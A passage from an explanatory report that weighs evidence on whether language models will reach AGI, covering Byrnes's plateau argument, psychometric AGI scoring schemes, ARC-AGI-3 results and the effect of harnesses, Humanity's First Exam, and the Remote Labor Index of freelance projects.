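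Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. Suppose Alice hears Bob make a remark she doesn't understand. Pre-training on that remark would make a language model more likely to produce it in the same context. Alice instead asks Bob what he means, and she would probably learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat his words. She can still benefit from predicting what Bob would say, but Byrnes distinguishes such prediction from imitation, which turns an observation directly into behaviour.

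Greenblatt doesn't think the distinction settles much. Language models trained on miscellaneous code get better at many other tasks, so they evidently learn more from the data than phrases to repeat. The important question is whether developers can find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm can't use it directly. Greenblatt has the stronger case, because developers have a great deal of text and strong commercial reasons to try, and Byrnes's example shows only that one crude way of adding imitation would fail. Byrnes's fallback is only an expectation that any such mixture will turn out no better than a language model.

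Byrnes also compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, language models would automate a large share of human work, and then a new paradigm running on vast computing resources would surpass the best people over a year or two. That scenario is very different from one involving a small group with a few chips. The head-start argument would still fail, though, if language models could never automate all human work.

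In a further comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI. If AGI comes before 2035, he thought it about 65% likely that language models will have been the key paradigm, and said he could hardly imagine going below 30% or above 90%. For superintelligence built basically by scaling language models, his guess was nearer 30%. So a leading critic of the essay still left a substantial chance that another approach gets there first. He disagrees with Byrnes mainly about how sudden it would be and how few resources it would take.

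### Chess engines and the word "plateau"

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his April 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs show no sign of a plateau, since Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the one from 2023. But he said that none of them will take over the world, and that on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, they would stay at 50% indefinitely. He now says that language models may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at others that matter enough to keep them from transforming the world.

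The new wording describes his view better, but it also protects that view from most of the evidence people cite against it. Rising scores in mathematics and programming are what one would expect if language models are like very good chess engines. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 doesn't contradict him, since it could be another case of a machine excelling at what it already did well.

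Stockfish can only play chess, whereas a single language model can write code, translate, and explain a contract, and it learned many of these skills without separate training for each. But some of this breadth comes from work on one field at a time. The K2 Team, for example, merged five specialised versions into one model. The comparison with chess therefore understates how general current language models are, but it could still hold for whatever abilities they continue to lack.

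An AI that built a billion-dollar business unaided, which is Byrnes's own example, would be decisive evidence against his view. But that evidence would come too late to help anyone predict the outcome, and few capable adults could pass the same test. Researchers could test his view earlier by choosing in advance some abilities that language models are weak at, then measuring them in successive models. If language models are like chess engines, which don't get better at trivia as they get better at chess, their scores on those abilities should stay about flat. Steady improvement on tasks that developers had not specifically trained for would be evidence against his view.

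Improvement that came only after targeted training would be harder to interpret. Byrnes could call it more of the task-by-task engineering he expects. But if language models have a finite number of weaknesses, developers could fix them one by one and reach AGI anyway. Language models would never reach AGI only if new situations kept arising that nobody had trained them for. The most direct evidence against Byrnes's view would be a language model that became good at an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, without intervention from its developers.

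## Test batteries that score models against the range of human abilities

Byrnes's comparison with chess engines implies that some human abilities will stay beyond language models however much the models improve at other things. To test this, or the opposite claim that the models can already do most cognitive work, researchers need a list of human abilities that was made without language models in mind. Psychologists have such a list, and AI researchers have begun to use it to measure how far the best models are from AGI.

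### From human abilities to a score

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain it. Later psychologists used factor analysis, which finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Their results led to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, so someone can still be good with words and bad at rotating shapes in their head.

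In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned this theory into a score. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their co-author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and builds its ten domains from the rest. Each domain counts for 10% of the score.

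Within a domain, a system earns points for narrow abilities. In reasoning, it can earn two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback). The test has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can pose suitable tasks and grade the answers by hand, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test but leaves much to the grader's judgement.

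| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

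GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one learns today and use it next week. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely according to the paper, and seven came from reasoning. In those domains, at least, developers made large gains without abandoning the language-model approach.

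GPT-5 is now several releases old, and nobody seems to have published a full score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November, used the same figures. Vision has probably improved but not caught up with other abilities, since *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) traced 73% of the wrong answers on its elementary questions to visual perception.

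### How the averaging rule sets the distance

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 91%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores, written as fractions, and takes the tenth root, which gives 0.1^(1/10), or 79%. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals, here 10 ÷ (9 + 10), or 53%. All three belong to one family:

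M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. As p falls, strong abilities compensate less for weak ones. As p approaches negative infinity, the score approaches that of the weakest ability, 10%. The same system is 9 points short of 100% under the arithmetic mean, 21 under the geometric mean, 47 under the harmonic mean, and 90 if only the weakest ability counts.

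The rule also changes how fast the system seems to improve. The table shows the effect of raising the weak ability from 10% to 20%.

| Rule | Before | After | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91% | 92% | 11% |
| Geometric | 79% | 85% | 28% |
| Harmonic | 53% | 71% | 40% |

If the weak ability kept gaining ten points a year, the system would reach 100% in nine years under every rule. Someone who saw only the 91% might expect the system to get there much sooner.

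In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied stricter scoring rules to the results of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using an early version of the data that gave GPT-5 58%. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16% and its harmonic mean was zero. GPT-4 scored zero on both. Fourati's preferred measure averages the generalized mean over all exponents from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean), and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

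GPT-5's low figures come mostly from one domain, memory storage, where it scored zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of full marks. That constant is arbitrary, and with one thousandth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31% rather than 16%. The 24% figure partly depends on the constant too. Fourati also tried raising only the memory storage score, from zero to 30%. That adds three points to the arithmetic mean, but by the same formula it raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

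Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The strict rules are closer to the meaning of AGI used here, because a system that fails at one kind of cognitive work has not matched a capable adult across the full range. But they depend on the assumption that a weak ability can't be bypassed. Developers already get around poor memory by giving models very long passages to read, and around unreliable recall by connecting them to search engines. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long passages are inefficient and fail on tasks that need context built up over days or weeks. How much a zero in memory should count depends on whether they are right.

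### Profiles measured against real people

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their battery to a sample of people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) object that earlier efforts lack robust human comparisons, and propose a way to supply them. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

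Evaluators would test a system on tasks that its developers have never seen and that an outside party has checked. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. They would not combine these percentages into a total, so a high score in mathematics couldn't make up for a low one in learning.

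Few people score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly in line with human test results, about one in eleven would. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a more even profile than most people.

The paper scores no actual models and gives only hypothetical sample profiles. Much of the framework still lacks good tests, and Burnell and colleagues identify large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, opened a contest to design tests for five of the ten faculties. Byrnes expects language models to fail at learning, but the framework can't yet test his prediction because it lacks good tests of that faculty.

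Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its harness, since that is what people will use. They admit this creates problems. If a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want to know whether the underlying ability is there, so the two frameworks could give the same product quite different marks.

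### Whether one factor explains the scores

If models had a general factor like g in people, high scores on a few tests would be good evidence about their untested abilities. Krakauer looked for such a factor by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the results are missing. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in people.

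Some of that is due to time, since later models are better at nearly everything. With the upward trend removed, the share was 77%. Krakauer also analysed successive periods separately, using four benchmarks. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer interprets this as the start of specialisation, with some models better at long chains of reasoning and others at broad recall.

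The decline is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies, because the 64% comes from just four models. When Krakauer added models in order of release and kept the earlier ones in the sample, the factor never explained less than 90% on the same four benchmarks. Newer results also count against a decline. *GIM* (2026) scored models including GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus in seven cognitive categories, and the models that were strong overall were strong in nearly every category. Creativity may be less uniform, since the leading models in *AGC-Bench* (2026) also did best overall but none led in every creative domain.

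Even a perfect general factor among models would not show that they have general intelligence. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so it can't detect an ability that all of them lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so adding that test to Krakauer's data would have given the analysis no information about how they differ. A strong factor shows that developers' methods raise many scores together, but the tests may still leave out things an adult can do.

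### Nearly finished, or a different kind of system

The 2025 scores only partly support premise 1 of the head-start argument. GPT-5 scored at or near full marks in knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but well below that in most other domains. How much this matters depends on why the scores are so uneven. Language models may be nearly complete systems that lack a few abilities, or they may work so differently from people that they only seem close to general intelligence on the tasks people have thought to list.

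Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that only a few gaps separate current models from general intelligence. The article, whose first author also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, examines where GPT-5 lost points in each domain. On part of a spatial reasoning test, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to solve the remaining problems in spatial reasoning, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the first reasoning models but smaller than the transformer.

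Their best evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test. When testers presented the puzzles as images, models scored lower than most people. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people. This suggests that the models could already reason well enough and were misreading the images, which is a much narrower fault than poor reasoning.

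*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training to give a reason to expect such gaps. If training effort is limited and developers direct most of it at certain abilities, those abilities will improve more than the others. Developers could then fill the gaps by directing more effort at the weak abilities, but other abilities would suffer unless they had enough in common with the weak ones to benefit too.

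*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) supports the less favourable interpretation. It attributes jaggedness to missing mental processes, including metacognition, flexible thinking and the updating of knowledge. People with uneven abilities use these processes to compensate, as when a student who gets a bad mark works harder. The paper argues that without them, a model's success on one task is a poor guide to how it will do on the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

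Human test batteries are especially vulnerable to this problem. A short memory test is informative about a person because the ability it samples comes with many others in people. Someone who can retell yesterday's story can usually also learn the routines of a new office. A model might pass the same test by looking up a saved transcript and still be unable to learn the job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the psychometric approach with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can pass a system on a favourable subset. But it notes that a test can cover many domains without requiring a system to cope with new conditions.

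The most useful experiment would be to freeze a model, then have psychologists write tests of abilities its developers had never targeted. A model close to general intelligence should do about as well on these as on the familiar tests, apart from known weaknesses, while one that only looks close on the listed tasks should score lower each time new abilities are added. Researchers could also use the trials on professional tasks to check whether battery scores predict success at work for models as g does for people.

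Another sign would be whether a model improves at other tasks after developers fix one weakness. If it gained durable memory and then got better at planning, office work and unfamiliar games without further training, memory would have been the missing part. If it only passed memory tests, the weakness would lie deeper. GPT-5 scored zero on memory, so its results can't show which would happen.

### Rival definitions of AGI

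Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, a system can be general without being very good, as the early models were, or superhuman at a narrow task, like a pocket calculator. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term before companies did, has a different test in the same article. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

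These definitions favor different contenders. Under Agüera y Arcas's, language models have already reached general intelligence. Bach's requires efficient learning, the brain's main advantage, so a language model that did every job well could still fail if it had needed most of the internet to learn how. A standard based on what an adult can do allows any training method.

Companies have made the term even vaguer. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. Google DeepMind's older scheme, Levels of AGI, separates breadth from skill, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports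 that its 2025 update rated existing systems as "emerging" but not "competent" AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects human-level intelligence as a definition because people differ enormously and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining scores on them. This objection is a good reason to distrust small differences in scores, but it matters less when a model scores zero on something almost every adult can do.

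Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more demanding test, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against the view that language models can't go far beyond the knowledge in their training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1912 is probably a small fraction of the trillions of tokens a modern model needs, and the model might fail because it had too little training data. Almost no capable adult could pass the test, and a system that passed might still lack ordinary human abilities, such as remembering a colleague's name.

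### Why a percentage is not a time

The simple model of the race divides the remaining distance to AGI by the rate of progress. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery, models gained 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 12 points a year. At that rate, they would gain the remaining 43 points in three and a half years and reach AGI in early 2029.

But 23 of the 43 missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which did not improve at all between the two models. The annual gain came entirely from the other seven domains, three of which now have little or no room to improve. Anyone who extrapolates the total scores in a straight line is assuming that progress in mathematics and vision will lead to progress in memory.

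The flat scores may also miss some progress, because the marking is coarse. The retrieval and speed scores could each jump without any new discovery. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's models hallucinated much less than GPT-5, so a different company's model might have scored higher on retrieval. Speed depends partly on hardware and on how long a model spends on easy questions.

These percentages also don't help predict when a brain-derived algorithm might reach general intelligence. A toy simulation of the cortex would score about zero on every battery, whether its inventors needed one more idea or fifty more years to build a working system.

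In October 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half marks in every domain, including memory storage. The forecast therefore depends on a breakthrough in continual learning that Khoja and Hiscott say is still missing. The rise in scores from 27% to 57% does not help predict when that breakthrough will come.

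## Tests designed to be easy for people and hard for machines

When a test covers a known set of human abilities, developers can work on each ability in turn. The ARC tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, avoid this by using puzzles that developers have not seen. Untrained people can solve them, but the best models mostly can't when a test is first released. The speed and means by which models then catch up are evidence about the claim that incremental work will close the remaining gaps.

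### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet equates intelligence with efficient learning rather than skill, because developers can increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. A program that has played millions of games of Go plays superbly, but its skill is a poor guide to how well it would play an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Like Joscha Bach's standard, this is stricter than matching a capable adult, because it also counts how much practice a system needed.

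ARC-AGI-1, the original test, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as symmetry, containment and objects that move. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. Making language models larger helped little, and even in early 2026, models that answered without first reasoning did poorly. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. These were still language models, but closing the gap with people took a new idea, reasoning before answering, as well as more computing power.

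A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with thirty seconds for the originals. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### One game and how ARC Prize scores it

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small video games. In one game, code-named tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, and the only controls are up to five keys, an undo and a click. The player has to discover what each control does, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough that a player might win it by luck, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier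 ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of tu93 in which the model could write and run its own code. The model began with a program to find a path through the maze and added rules for combat. It then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

The score depends on both finishing levels and using few actions. If a reference human finished a level in h actions and the model took a actions, the level earns (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above full marks. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the marks and the last a third. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without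 lowering its score.

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means by reporting that humans can solve 100% of the games. The reference count h is roughly the median among only the people who finished the level. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

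### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. A model would score 0.5% if it matched the reference human's efficiency on the easy first level of about four five-level games, out of the 55 games used for the ranking, and completed no other levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found no improvement in the next two models. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's results with figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

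| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

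GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the first model to reach 100%.

ARC Prize also runs contests in which entrants work offline with limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, though nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model compressed to fit on one workstation graphics card. Its weights were not trained on the test games. It learned each game by testing guesses in short runs of moves and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Within nine months of the launch, a good score no longer required a leading company's model.

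### What the two harnesses do

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other because the two handle memory differently. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move, keeping only a record of the moves and any notes the model wrote in its visible reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in July the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at every move with only brief notes to help.

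The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. When its staff applied them to GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

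GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard harness cost $26,098. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because it then worked through the game in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

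Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but these results come from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

ARC Prize had originally refused to count any harness beyond its own minimal one. It had reason to be wary, since a harness that researchers at Duke University developed on three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on yet another. The Decoder reports that in July Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes scores both with its standard harness and with such settings, though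 it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

Chollet's line is also a sensible way to decide what belongs to the language-model paradigm. Developers build and sell these models with a way to retain their own reasoning, and people also remember their plans from one move to the next, so the 99.9% counts as the paradigm's result. If a harness contains tactics that its designers worked out for these particular games, the score partly reflects the designers' intelligence.

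### Why the gap closed so fast

In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took models' poor results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the reference human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize's staff, who had expected models that could win a game to still need much more exploration than people. They found instead that a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person.

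Part of the original gap came from the harness, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will look worse at learning than it is. But better memory can't explain most of the rise. Scores went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months with the standard harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games with both memory settings on.

Training aimed at the test is harder to rule out. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened with its earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, the model named the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt included neither the colour code nor the name of the test. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare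 for like this because 110 of its 135 games are hidden and deliberately unlike the public ones. A company could still train on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

This matters more to Chollet than it does for the head-start argument. If a gap closes within a year of someone building a test for it, incremental work can close it, even if the skill comes from more training data or built-in knowledge. The argument would be weakened only if new gaps kept appearing, as Byrnes expects.

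First scores on new tests are the best evidence on this point, because developers have had no chance to prepare for them. The Decoder noted that leading systems had effectively saturated the two older tests by the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Yet they scored below 1% on the new one. The harness accounts for some of that drop, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the earlier progress was narrow. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A first score of 40% with the adapter would suggest that models had gained a broader ability to learn, while another score near zero would support Byrnes's argument.

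Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not answer his main objection. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, the games follow fixed rules, and a model's notes help it in only one game. Someone learning a job has to build on months of experience in a place where the rules and goals change. ARC Prize itself calls the scope "tightly bounded" and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The ARC tests are more useful than human-ability batteries for spotting a challenger, because a system needs no language or factual knowledge to take them. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. A neural network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Neither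 is a brain-derived algorithm, and both score far below the best language models. But a brain-derived algorithm that learned efficiently might do well on these tests long before it could hold a conversation.

### Failing easy questions some of the time

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues released in November 2026, tests for lapses in abilities that models mostly have, whereas ARC-AGI-3 was built around an ability they seemed to lack. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the 544 questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations on its wording, objects or layout. For the originals, the team chose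 questions that some model had already got wrong and that were simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Given four tries, the best five got at least one right answer in every family of related questions, so no type of question was entirely beyond them. Visual perception was the source of 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, because a model that misreads a picture can't recover the missing detail by thinking longer.

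This exam measures how reliably a model does things that anyone would expect it to get right, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest things it can do. An employer who wants to hand over routine work needs to know how reliable the model is, and a model can prove famous theorems without becoming more reliable on simple tasks.

How the questions were chosen affects what the scores mean. Suppose a model gets one easy question in a thousand wrong, and a team tries 100,000 questions and keeps the 100 that the model fails. If those failures were random slips, the model will get nearly all of them right on a second try and appear to have improved, but if they came from a fixed weakness, it will fail nearly all of them again. Neither score would show that the model gets 99.9% of easy questions right. Similarly, the 86% does not estimate how dependable models are in ordinary use, and the 73% depends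 partly on which kinds of failure the team collected.

Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter on very hard questions. Its designers rejected any question that leading models could answer, which helps explain why GPT-4o scored only 2.7% at first, according to the University of Sydney (2026). *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes for additional simple tasks that defeat leading models. People will probably find such tasks for as long as models make any mistakes, so a steady supply of failures on simple tasks is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Recording how many simple questions people have to try before they find one that the best model gets wrong would be more informative. If that number rose from ten to ten thousand, models would have become far more dependable, even if they scored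 just as low on each new exam.

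## Models tried on real professional work

The first premise of the head-start argument is largely about work, but exams and puzzle games can't show whether anyone would accept a model's work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that most tests of AI on professional tasks still follow the logic of older language-processing tests, so a higher score is not reliable evidence that a system can do the work. Three trials come closer to showing whether a system can, because they use tasks that people needed done and apply the standard of a client, an employer or a software maintainer.

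### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). One spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

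The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent works alone from the client's brief and files and hands in a finished product. The evaluators compare the two as a reasonable client would.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4% by February 2026, and the best rate eight months after the launch was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better test conditions explain little of this rise. The first agents had only an hour per project and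 little of the software they needed, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the evaluators fixed both problems.

The Lowdown Blog (2026) summarises the common early failures: agents did poor-quality work on nearly half the projects, left more than a third incomplete, and made basic technical errors, such as handing in corrupt files, in nearly a fifth. Some failures were hard to spot, such as a dashboard of world happiness data that looked adequate at first glance (The Washington Post, 2026).

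The blog attributes many of the failures to weak visual understanding and a lack of long-term memory. Poor vision is the more convincing explanation. The designers chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so the index is full of detailed design, animation and 3D work, and an agent can't correct mistakes in its draft that it can't see. Memory of past feedback should matter less, because each agent gets one attempt and no feedback, but forgetting earlier steps could still spoil a long project.

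The tools also contributed to the failures. Brand and Burnham point out that one of the harnesses ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. Another harness relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text. These accounts describe models from 2025 and early 2026, so we can't tell from them which weaknesses explain the 59% of projects that Fable 5.2 still failed.

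Suppose a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project. If ties were rare, evaluators would prefer the second version only about half the time, so 100% is not the right human benchmark either. If evaluators judge strictly by comparison, 41.3% may be closer to professional quality than it sounds. To find out, researchers would have to pay other freelancers to do the same projects.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

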